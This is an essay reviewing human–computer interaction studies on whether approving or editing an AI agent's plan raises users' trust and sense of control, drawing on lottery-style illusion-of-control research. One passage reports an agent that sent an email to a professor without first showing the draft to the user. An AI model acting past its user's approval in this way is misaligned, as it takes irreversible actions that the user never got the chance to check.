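Some of the open questions could be answered without a new experiment. *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the code, the data and the interfaces that participants used. The interfaces should show how the confidence question was worded. Other researchers could use the data to check whether people who made a plan worse were as confident in it as those who left it unchanged. They could also check whether editing lowered confidence more for flawed plans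 than for sound ones, which would be the first sign that editing made users more discerning.

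## Can trust rise when the plan is no better?

He and colleagues asked people about each plan only once, so their experiment could not show trust rising. Three smaller studies found more trust or confidence in agents whose work had not clearly improved. In one, users chose where the agent should revise its plan, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance. In the other two, the researchers changed how the agent presented its work, and nobody approved a plan. These results suggest that a tidy plan may look right as soon as someone reads it, which is a simpler explanation than approval.

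### Choosing where an agent revises its plan

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* is the study that comes closest to testing participation. Thirty people judged plans for a robot with two grippers that had to carry balls to particular rooms. The plans were lists of simple actions, such as picking up ball 3 in room 1, moving to room 2 and dropping it there. Each participant saw two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

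One planner was a conventional search program that always produced a correct plan. The other three used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and were correct half the time. One of these gave only the plan, and another also explained whether the plan worked and, if not, why. The third let participants choose between two highlighted steps, then showed a revised plan in which everything from the chosen step onwards was new.

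Participants rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 when they first saw a plan, and again a little later. Between the two ratings, they learned whether plans from the search program or from GPT-4o alone were correct. With the revision planner, they saw the revised plan but did not learn whether it was correct.

| Planner | Trust before | Trust after | Plans judged correctly (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
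| Search program | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with revision | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 |

Trust in the revision planner rose by 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about two points. In the second ratings, compared with GPT-4o alone, participants trusted the revision planner 0.6 points more and the search program 2.4 points more, so being right made about four times as much difference to trust as offering a revision.

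The revision cannot account for all of the 0.6 points. A gap of 0.15 already existed in the first ratings, and another 0.12 came from the drop in trust in GPT-4o alone after participants learned whether its plans worked. Nobody told them when a revised plan was wrong, so their trust in the revision planner could not drop for that reason.

The researchers suggest that trust rose without better plans, because the same model wrote the original and the revision. But a model can do better on a second attempt, especially if the user has pointed it to the faulty step. For one problem in the paper's appendix, revising from step 2 gives a correct plan and revising from step 5 gives an incorrect one. The user's choice of step determined whether that plan would work, so the user had actual control. The researchers don't report how often revision repaired or spoiled a plan, so some of the extra trust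 may have been deserved.

Participants judged 69% of plans correctly with the revision planner and 76% with GPT-4o alone, a difference that was also not significant. The researchers suspect overtrust: people may assume that a planner able to revise its plan will correct its mistakes, and so check the revised plan less carefully. The accuracy score can't confirm this, because rejecting a correct plan lowers it as much as accepting a wrong one.

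Participants using the planner with explanations read whether each plan worked before deciding whether to accept it, and still got 12% of these decisions wrong. This suggests how much error to expect from inattention or confusion, which could easily also explain the difference of seven percentage points between the other two planners.

### Hearing the steps without approving them

An experiment with an in-car assistant separates seeing an agent's steps from approving them. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 employees of a car company sit in a mock-up car and read requests aloud. One request was to drive to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%.

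Each participant tried two versions of the assistant. For this request, the silent version displayed "I am planning..." and showed no further progress for about half a minute, then explained everything it had done. The other version gave an update every five seconds, reporting that it had found the contact, found the address and was checking the battery, then gave a shorter summary. Both versions took the same amount of time and produced the same route. The researchers had scripted all the responses, and participants could not approve or change the steps.

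Participants rated their trust once for each version, after four tasks. They trusted the version with updates about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.60), so the true effect could be tiny. If the effect is real, better evidence is unlikely to explain it, because participants had heard much the same information from both versions by the time they rated their trust. The gain was larger among people who knew language models well, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either.

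The rise is about as large as the one in the robot study. The two studies used different questions, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but trust can rise this much without users taking part in planning. Participants also rated the version with updates as more dependable, on a measure that covers perceived control and predictability, although they had no more control over it than over the silent version.

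The experiment can't show that the plan itself raised trust. The updates mixed planned steps with results and filled an awkward silence. They raised the assistant's perceived speed by 1.01 standard deviations but trust by only 0.38, so participants may have trusted it more because it seemed responsive. A version that only said "working on it" would have helped test this, but Kirmayr and colleagues left it out to keep the experiment manageable.

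The assistant also never made a mistake. In real use, a driver who hears that it has found the wrong Bergheim can object before the car sets off, and rightly trust it less. Spoken steps might therefore make drivers' trust more accurate when the assistant makes mistakes, even if they only increase trust when it doesn't.

### More confidence in finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise changed the presentation and kept the quality of the work the same. With their redesigned display of requirements and assumptions, participants' average confidence in their own verdicts rose from 4.17 to 4.60 out of 7. The researchers estimated a Hedges' g of 0.56, a medium effect by convention. Hedges' g is a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. With only 12 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.19 to 2.51, so the true effect could be a decrease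 in confidence.

Accuracy hardly changed. Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). They caught no more of the wrong answers with the new display. The two extra correct verdicts came from accepting every correct answer, whereas participants had rejected two with the old display. Of the answers they accepted, 67% were correct with the old display and 69% with the new one, so they had almost no more reason to trust an answer they had accepted.

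Participants' confidence also became a less reliable sign of whether they were right to accept an answer. With the old display, they were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. If a larger study finds the same pattern, the redesign removed a signal that could have helped users decide when to check again.

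Participants gave these verdicts after execution. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had given the agent a task and come back to find it finished, so the confidence ratings are about their judgement of a result and can't be read as trust in a plan. Participants had to give a verdict with both displays, so accepting an answer can't explain why confidence differed between them.

### Does approving a flawed plan raise confidence in it?

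There appears to be no direct evidence that approving a plan raises trust when the plan is no better. No published experiment with an AI agent seems to have measured people's confidence in the same flawed plan before and after they approved it, and compared them with a group that only read it.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) provides the closest measurements. Participants worked on planning tasks and could ask an AI system for advice. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after completing each plan. Those who asked for advice became more confident in the AI, and those who declined it became more confident in themselves.

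Participants chose whether to ask for advice, and those who asked may simply have been advised well, so the ratings don't show that people come to favour whatever they chose to rely on. Asking for advice also differs from approving a finished plan, and participants rated the AI's ability, not a particular plan known to be flawed.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the code that participants handed over with high confidence did have known flaws. But the researchers measured confidence only after the work was done, so it could have been just as high before participants accepted the code. The hypothesis about approval therefore remains untested.

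### When a plan looks right from the start

Users can be confident in a flawed plan without approving it if it looks right on first reading. One of He and colleagues' participants praised how organised the plans were and wrote that "the step by step and numerical planning allows it to make sense". Neatness may be a sign of care when a person writes a plan, but a language model can produce neat, numbered steps whether or not the plan will work. Neatness is evidence that a plan is sound only if sound plans tend to be neater than flawed ones.

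Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people reason this way in an earlier study, in which 12 participants judged an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder, and the reasons people gave are more informative than these rates. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one of them wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". They judged whether the approach was sensible, not whether each step had worked. The same mistake is easy to make with the currency plan, since a sensible person would also log in and then make the transactions.

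Tidy plans don't always make people trust an agent. Another of He and colleagues' participants found the agent "very robotic, which makes it difficult to trust". In the robot study, all the planners wrote orderly plans, yet people correctly judged about three quarters of the plans GPT-4o wrote alone before they learned the answer, compared with the half they would have got right by guessing. A robot plan contains almost everything a reviewer needs to check it, because she can follow each ball from room to room and see where it ends up. To check the currency plan, she also has to know how the agent turns steps into actions. So a plan's appearance probably misleads people most when its content is hard to check.

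Access to AI advice can make people much more confident in their answers, even when the advice is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. One experiment measured the confidence of 812 people. When no money was at stake, those who could consult the AI averaged 75.9 out of 100 for confidence in their answers, compared with 29.6 for those who could not. They were right only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without AI. (People without AI declined to answer more often, which lowered their average confidence, but even if every refusal had counted as zero, their remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.) Marcoccia and colleagues think the fluency of the AI's answers may have raised confidence, but acknowledge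 that people may also have trusted the AI or found it easier to commit once they had an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people let AI take over their reasoning like this. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, their participants were right about 46% of the time without AI and 31% with faulty advice, and became more confident even when the advice was wrong. Participants in these experiments did not approve or edit plans.

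If people trust the AI itself, that would suggest automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated aids even when there are signs that they are wrong. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. One participant noticed that it wasn't using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong result. This participant had seen a warning sign, so a neat presentation can't be the whole explanation for their trust.

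Automation bias can also grow with experience, because people check an aid less as they come to trust it. Participants in the in-car study would likewise accept fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. A user who has approved twenty sound plans may barely read the next one before approving it. Her trust in it will be high because the earlier plans were sound.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions" sounds clear but leaves out which commands the agent will send to the bank. Marcoccia and colleagues cite related research in which people who had searched the internet overestimated how well they could explain things. A plan might have a similar effect if users mistake knowing the outline for understanding the details. This is an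 extrapolation from other tasks, but it would help explain why so many people trusted the currency plan.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying one thing at a time and asking about trust before anyone makes a decision. If appearance raises trust, people should trust a flawed plan less when the same steps are worded clumsily. If automation bias is the cause, they should check the same plan more carefully when they believe a colleague wrote it. If they overestimate their understanding, their trust should fall when they try to explain how the agent will carry out each step.

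## Why do users feel in control through features they rarely use?

Users can value a control without using it. Kumar and colleagues watched 24 people use their plan mode for Excel, and 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the plan's steps, which they saw as a way to steer the agent. Only two edited the plan in the pane built for that purpose. Only ten changed the first plan at all, mostly by typing a request in the chat, so at least four of the people who praised editing never changed that plan.

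These remarks are the main evidence that unused controls can raise a user's sense of control. We can't tell from them how large the effect is, or whether anyone would have missed the editing tools if the plan had been read-only. Participants preferred plan mode overall, but it differed from the alternative in other ways, some of which probably mattered more.

### A preferred mode with similar results

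Each participant did one task in plan mode and one in "Act Mode", in which the same agent started changing the spreadsheet immediately. Half of them built a personal budget and a personal schedule from scratch. The other half searched large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. Participants had about 15 minutes for each task, and no task had a single right answer. In plan mode, the agent first asked clarifying questions, such as what period the budget should cover, and then wrote a plan for the user to review.

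Afterwards, participants compared the modes on 14 statements, including one about which tool they could steer better towards their goals. They tended to prefer plan mode on nearly all the favourable statements. They also said more often of act mode than of plan mode that it had steered them towards its own goals. Plan mode required more attention, and tasks took an average of 10.4 minutes with it, compared with 8.8 in act mode.

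The difference almost disappeared when participants described each spreadsheet separately. Sixteen felt creatively responsible for the one they made in Plan Mode, and 14 for the one they made in Act Mode. Twenty-two were very satisfied with their Plan Mode spreadsheet, and 23 with their Act Mode one. People may feel they steered an agent well and still see the result as the agent's work. The question format could also explain the gap, since choosing between two tools can reveal a slight preference that choosing between "I am responsible" and "the agent is responsible" would miss.

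The spreadsheets were also similar. Budgets had a median of 9 features in plan mode and 10.5 in act mode, and participants choosing a holiday or film used a median of 4.5 columns of data in plan mode and 5 in act mode. But similar counts don't show that participants' choices had no effect, because the counts would miss much of what a user might want to control. For example, Kumar and colleagues illustrate their tool with a woman who removes debt payments from her planned budget because she has no debts. Their coding scheme recorded whether a budget compared expenses across categories, and hers would have done so with or without that edit.

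### Questions, a visible plan or editing tools?

To see how people told the agent what they wanted, the researchers counted each requirement a participant stated, such as a chart to include or a criterion for filtering films. They also recorded what had prompted it:

| When participants stated a requirement | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Without any prompting | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to a clarifying question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
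| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In plan mode, the agent's questions drew out about six times as many requirements per task, on average, as the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, so nearly everyone was steering the agent this way while leaving the editing tools unused. A participant who said that plan mode was easier to steer may well have been thinking of the questions.

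The agent's questions mostly led users to state requirements earlier and in more detail. Participants stated about the same number of new requirements in both modes (6.5 and 6.4), but in Act Mode they stated over a third of these only after the agent had changed the spreadsheet. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agent often asked about things users would have mentioned later anyway, or that Act Mode would have got right without asking. That would explain how answering questions could improve the experience without improving the spreadsheet.

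But the table records only what people said. A user who reads the plan, agrees with it and approves it adds no requirement, even though reading it may be what made her feel in charge. One participant compared the plan to a "game plan" that he or she could see and add to, so it is hard to separate the value of seeing the plan from the value of being able to change it.

Differences between tasks also suggest that the questions weren't the whole explanation. Compared with Act Mode, Plan Mode drew out 2.8 more requirements for the schedule, the largest difference for any task, and 1.4 more for the budget. But participants favoured Plan Mode more for the longer tasks, the budget and the holiday. Perhaps an outline is more reassuring when there is more work to follow. Each of these averages comes from only about six people, so the evidence is weak.

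Merely having the editing tools can't explain the preference for plan mode either. People who analysed data had the same tools as people who built spreadsheets, but when asked about steering, the data analysis group was neutral or leaned towards Act Mode.

Some participants preferred to steer by looking at a result and correcting it. Seven said that Act Mode made this easier or quicker, and one of them liked that "you can just change your mind on the fly". The nine people who stated many requirements at the start of both tasks also enjoyed Act Mode more. They didn't need the agent's questions as much, and they probably had less need for a plan to remind them what they had left out.

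Participants may have praised editing partly because of how the researchers introduced the two modes. Before people used Plan Mode, the facilitator demonstrated the pane and told them they could edit the plan directly. Act Mode had no comparable features to demonstrate. At the end, participants explained their answers aloud to the same facilitator, so those who mentioned editing may have been recalling the demonstration. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, which has since released the feature, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they interpreted the data.

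To separate the three explanations, an experiment would need to have the agent ask everyone the same questions, then show some people no plan, some a read-only plan, and some a plan they could edit. If those who could edit the plan felt more in control than those who could only read it, even when they made no changes, the unused editing tools would be the cause. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such tools have value even when nobody uses them. Their interviews make this plausible, but the two modes they compared differ in too many other ways to establish it.

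### When people use the controls

Users also felt more in control in an earlier experiment on data analysis, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a similar finding. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 18 experienced Python users three versions of an AI data analyst. One worked like an ordinary chatbot, writing and running code for the whole task at once. A "phasewise" version let users edit its assumptions about the data, then its plan, then its code. A "stepwise" version went through the task one step at a time and let users edit the assumptions and code for each step.

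The researchers chose tasks that were too hard for the AI alone. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, it would overlook the company's sub-brands and misread the ratings. The researchers ran every task ten times on each version, and the AI failed every time. Participants therefore had to find the mistakes and steer the AI to a correct answer.

Users felt significantly more in control with both editable versions than with the chatbot, by 0.42 standard deviations in each case. They also found it easier to step in and fix things, but did not rate the AI as significantly easier to steer overall. Their sense of control may have come partly from having more places to intervene, even when it was still hard to get the AI to do the right thing.

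Performance did not differ significantly. Participants took about 9 minutes per task with the chatbot, 10 with the stepwise version and 11 with the phasewise one. They eventually completed all but 7 of the 108 tasks, but the completion rate is a weak measure of the tools because the researcher helped. When participants said they had finished but mistakes remained, the researcher told them so and gave hints. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, 10 with the phasewise version and 8 with the stepwise version. The lower counts for the editable versions could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit.

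Unlike most people in the Excel study, these participants used their extra controls. They ran 82 side queries to explore the data, asked 26 questions about the code and had the AI rewrite selected code 17 times. The chatbot lacked all three features, and its users could not edit the code by hand. So the experiment is good evidence that people feel more in control when they have useful tools and need them, but we can't learn from it how unused tools affect their sense of control.

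In interviews, one participant said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical. With the chatbot's fixed assumptions, they would "just go with it". If others react the same way, an editable plan could lead users to read more carefully even when they change nothing. Other participants felt more confident using the chat, and one said they knew exactly how a prompt would affect the AI. The editable versions were less predictable: the AI sometimes appeared to ignore an edited assumption, and changing an early step discarded edits to later ones. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that actual control still needs to be measured.

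People also made heavy use of the controls in Cocoa, the system that lets scientists change a plan while carrying it out. Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers use it for questions from their own projects and compared it with a chat version of the same agent. Participants rated how easily they could steer the system towards doing something helpful. The median was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat version (p = 0.005), and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat version. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly.

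Participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa. They edited 28 of them, added 12 and deleted 4. They spent 37% of their time planning, correcting results or doing steps themselves, compared with 21% on the nearest equivalents in the chat. One participant said mistakes were hard to fix in the chat because it had "no concrete steps that it's following".

Even in Cocoa, people left about two-thirds of the steps as the agent had written them, and some were comfortable doing so because they could step in later. One participant let the whole plan run while thinking ahead, and saw this as saving time if no edits were needed. Feng and colleagues interpret this as confidence that the user could still redirect the agent. This is one person's account, but it shows how a control could matter to someone who isn't using it. The study can't separate this effect from the benefits of editing, and the researchers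 acknowledge that a version with a plan users could edit before execution would have been a useful comparison.

People seem to use editing tools more often when they see something to fix. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026, a different team from that of *Plan-Then-Execute*), 13 people at a research lab received plans that could contain errors and were asked to produce correct answers. Ten usually inspected and cleaned up a plan before running it. They felt that direct edits matched their intentions more closely than written instructions did. But adding more advanced editing tools did not improve the plans, which were slightly better with the basic tools. As the session went on, participants trusted the AI-assisted editing tools more and checked results less carefully.

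The Excel users, by contrast, had no reason to expect errors and had just told the agent what they wanted. Many may have left the plan alone because it suited them. Kumar and colleagues also raise the possibility that automation bias led people to accept what the agent treated as important. A short session could also make the tools look less useful than they are. In the lab, most of Feng and colleagues' participants assigned every step to the agent, and one said there was no time to do anything else. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading.

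### Wanting a say before an email goes out

Whether people want to approve what an agent does depends heavily on the action. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's own computer. After each of five tasks, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, both from 1 to 5:

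| Task | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the only task for which students rated their wish to approve higher than their trust. That comparison is loose because the two ratings measure different things. Differences between tasks are easier to interpret. Trust was 0.7 to 0.85 points lower for the email than for the other tasks, while the wish to approve was 1.8 to 2.25 points higher. The lower trust may partly reflect quality, since students also rated the email as the least successful result. But the wish to approve rose far more than trust fell, so distrust of the agent's work is unlikely to be the only reason for the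 increase.

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students remarked on this. One admitted telling it to send the message once written, but still thought there should be a safeguard, "simply because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". This student wanted a chance to intervene without knowing whether they would need it. Having that chance matters more when a mistake can't be undone, which may be why some of the Excel users were happy to let the agent start and correct it afterwards.

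Pochampally and colleagues argue that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action. Choosing the wrong assignment file could lose a student a grade, yet students wanted to approve the agent's action least in that task. But the agent only recommended a file, which the student would still have had to submit. With the email, the agent took the final step itself, another person would receive the message, and it could not be recalled. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which of these features mattered most, or how students would have felt if the agent had shown them a draft.

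Approving a plan would not have given these students the check they wanted, because the agent would not yet have started writing the message. To decide whether to include particular context, they would have to see the finished draft just before it went out.

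## Is the feeling of control an illusion?

Feeling in control is an illusion only if people have less control than they believe. The Excel users who praised editing tools they never touched may have been right to feel in control, since the tools worked. But psychologists have claimed since the 1970s that people can feel in control even of outcomes that depend purely on chance. If so, an "approve" button could make users overconfident just by giving them something to click.

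Newer evidence suggests that having a choice does not by itself make people expect a better outcome. Users of agents can still overestimate their control because they often don't know what their approval or edits will change.

### Langer's lottery tickets

The claim goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she defined the illusion as expecting a probability of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would show it in games of chance that had features normally associated with skill, namely competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

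*Deployment of Personal Luck* describes Langer's best-known experiment, in which an experimenter offered to sell people a lottery ticket at work. Some picked their own ticket, and others took the one the experimenter gave them. Before the draw, the experimenter asked what they would sell the ticket for. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, give the average prices as $8.67 for people who had chosen their ticket and $1.96 for people who hadn't. The choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so Langer took the gap as a sign that choosing had made people too confident.

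Another of her lotteries is closer to co-editing. Clark and Wohl (2021) explain that one group was involved with their ticket over several days, and another only on the day they bought it. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. The more involved group was more confident that their original ticket would win, and 64% of them kept it, compared with 32% of the other group.

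On Langer's account, reviewing a plan could also make users more confident of success, even if the plan doesn't change, because reading the steps, answering the agent's questions and clicking "approve" all resemble skilled work.

### Why a click can feel like control

Thompson and colleagues (1998), in *Illusions of control, underestimations, and accuracy*, proposed that people judge their control by a mental shortcut, the control heuristic. According to a later article, *Illusions of Control*, this judgment depends on whether people intended the outcome and whether their action seems connected to it. Both can be true even when the action made no difference.

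Suppose a bank agent waits for approval of the unsplit currency plan. The user clicks "approve", and a moment later the agent logs in and buys the euros. She wanted the purchase and it followed her click, so by this heuristic she will feel in control. She is partly in control, because the plan wouldn't have run without her approval. But her approval didn't make the plan any more likely to complete both transactions once it started.

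Someone who approves every plan also has little chance to correct this impression. In *Illusion of Control* (an experiment, not Langer's paper of almost the same name), people received an outcome that their actions did not affect. The researchers told some of them to try to get the outcome and others to investigate scientifically whether they controlled it. Only the second group tended to notice that they did not. The proposed explanation is that people who want an outcome keep acting, so they rarely see what happens when they do nothing. Likewise, a user who always approves never finds out whether her reviews make a difference.

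Approving and editing might also affect people differently. *Why we thought that action mindsets affect illusions of control* (Gollwitzer, 2003) discusses Gollwitzer and Kinney's 1989 hypothesis that people judge their control accurately while deciding whether to pursue a goal, but become too optimistic once they are planning how to pursue it. If this applies to people using agents, they should be more realistic about their control when deciding whether to approve a plan than when rewriting its steps. The results of *Plan-Then-Execute* don't fit this well, since people who could edit the plans were less confident about the planning.

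### Seventeen experiments on choice

Langer's prices don't directly measure how likely people thought they were to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that her tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked their ticket more. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win.

Bar-Hillel and Neter found evidence for this fear of regret. They gave students lottery tickets, then offered to exchange each ticket for a different one plus a little money. Fewer than half agreed, whereas over 90% accepted the same kind of offer for a pen. Further tests ruled out that students overestimated their own ticket's chances.

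Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm the illusion when they began a series of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, some people chose three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. A computer drew the winning number either before or after this. The two groups rated their chances of winning almost equally, at 5.49 and 5.45 on a nine-point scale. The researchers also found no effect of choosing in eight more experiments, in which they varied the lottery, concealed the odds, asked people to bet, or replaced the lottery with chocolates that looked identical.

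To check that their measures could detect an effect at all, the researchers compared useless choices with useful ones. In one experiment, six lottery numbers either all had a 35% chance of winning or had chances ranging from 10% to 60%. Participants could bet up to 50 cents. In another, participants imagined getting one of six chocolates, with or without labels showing the flavours, and predicted how much they would like it on a nine-point scale:

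| | People who chose | People who didn't choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average bet, equal odds | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Average bet, different odds | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Expected satisfaction, no labels | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Expected satisfaction, labels | 7.84 | 6.04 |

Having a choice made people significantly more optimistic only when choosing could help them. They could easily tell when it could, because they could see the odds or the flavours. Someone reviewing an agent's plan usually has no such information to show which of their choices matter.

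Four further experiments did produce what looked like the illusion. Participants estimated the chance that a box contained a $1 prize, and those who had chosen their box gave higher estimates. With three boxes, people who chose gave an average estimate of 35.6%, compared with 32.1% for people who didn't.

Klusowski and colleagues attribute this gap to what people believed before they chose. For example, a quarter of people might think from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance of winning, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people can choose, the first group will take the middle box, and the average estimate people give for their own box will be 37.5%. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, the average will be 33.3%. The choosers would seem about four percentage points more optimistic, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

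In the last two experiments, the researchers tested this explanation using each person's estimate of the chance of winning for the box they considered most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, that estimate should be higher after a choice. In one experiment, it averaged 39.9% among people who had not yet received a box, 38.4% among those who had chosen one and 39.7% among those who had got one at random. The other experiment also found no increase after choosing. In the first experiment, about a third of the people who gave their estimates before getting a box already thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal.

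Monson and colleagues repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people and got the same result. The boxes had unequal chances according to 22.0% of people who had chosen one, 22.2% of people given a random one and 20.7% of people who had not yet received one. The researchers calculated that the first two figures were 50 times more likely if choosing had no effect than if it had one. Superstitious people, who agreed for instance that horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence, were much more likely to think the chances were unequal.

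By the same reasoning, a user who approves a plan and then says it will work probably thought so before approving it. The case against an illusion is weaker for co-editing, which takes more effort than picking a box. Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice, and they acknowledge that involvement, familiarity or competition might still cause an illusion of control. Monson and colleagues likewise say that more time or engagement might change the result. Neither team repeated Langer's lottery experiment in which people were involved over several days, and both reported more confidence and kept their tickets. Earlier beliefs don't obviously explain that result, but one experiment from 1975 is weak evidence about people editing plans today.

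### People want some control, even a little

Even if choice doesn't create an illusion of control, people may value control for its own sake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied what happens when people get a small amount of real control. They started from the finding that people often reject a forecasting algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it does better than they do.

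In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

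The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Even if people used it perfectly, the option to adjust forecasts by up to two percentiles could reduce the average error of 17.5 points by at most 2. People found it nearly as attractive as an option to make adjustments five times larger, and those who had it changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts but cared little about how much they had.

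This looks more like a preference than an illusion. Participants knew exactly how far they could move each forecast, and the control was real. The researchers measured which method people chose and did not ask how much control they thought they had. Some participants may have overestimated how much a two-percentile adjustment could help them, but the researchers saw no interesting differences in confidence between the groups in either experiment. They found a similar preference when the forecasts came from another person. Allowing adjustments of five percentiles raised the share who used that person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%.

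A third experiment gives some evidence that control can affect trust. The researchers assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied but only slightly more confident in the method, and the difference in confidence could have been due to chance. Their forecasts were no more accurate than the model's own, and those with unlimited adjustments did significantly worse.

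But after everyone had learned how accurate their first forecasts were, people who had been able to adjust the model rated it more highly relative to themselves than people who had not. When they chose a method for the next round, 30% chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had never been able to adjust it. Having been able to adjust the model seems to have made some people more willing to use it unadjusted. Dietvorst and colleagues note another possible cause, which is that people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts themselves in the first round and so received no feedback on their own mistakes.

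Later research supports the basic effect, but with some doubts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a replication with 180 people, in which 73.9% used a model they could adjust and 51.1% used one they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect (63.9% against 60.2%). Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly confirmed the benefit of adjustable forecasts and reported problems reproducing it. They also let people shape the model before it made any forecasts, which is more like editing a plan. People were more willing to rely on the model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change the information it used, so the kind of control may matter even if the amount doesn't.

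Being more willing to use the model helped participants in these experiments because the model usually forecast better than they did. An edit button could similarly encourage people to use a good agent. The same willingness becomes overreliance if the button leads someone to accept a flawed plan unchanged.

### Controls that nobody uses

You can't reliably tell whether a control works from how often people use it. A driving instructor's car has a second brake pedal. If the learner drives well, the instructor never presses it, but still has control because pressing it would stop the car. In contrast, according to the blog post *Illusions of Control*, most building managers have deactivated the "close door" button in lifts, but people still press it.

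An edit button likewise gives users actual control if using it would change what the agent does, even if nobody uses it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action". Their users made similar spreadsheets with and without plan mode, but that doesn't show the control was an illusion, because a working edit button doesn't affect the result when users see nothing they want to change.

*Deployment of Personal Luck* describes the illusion of control as two related errors. People think they can influence a chance event, and they think they have the ability to do it. With an agent, the first belief is often true, because the agent's actions depend on what the user tells it, but users are more likely to be wrong about the second belief.

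In the currency task, for example, everyone with editing tools had actual control over the second transaction, but most failed to repair the plan. If they felt sure they could correct any serious problem, they were overestimating their control, even though the tools worked.

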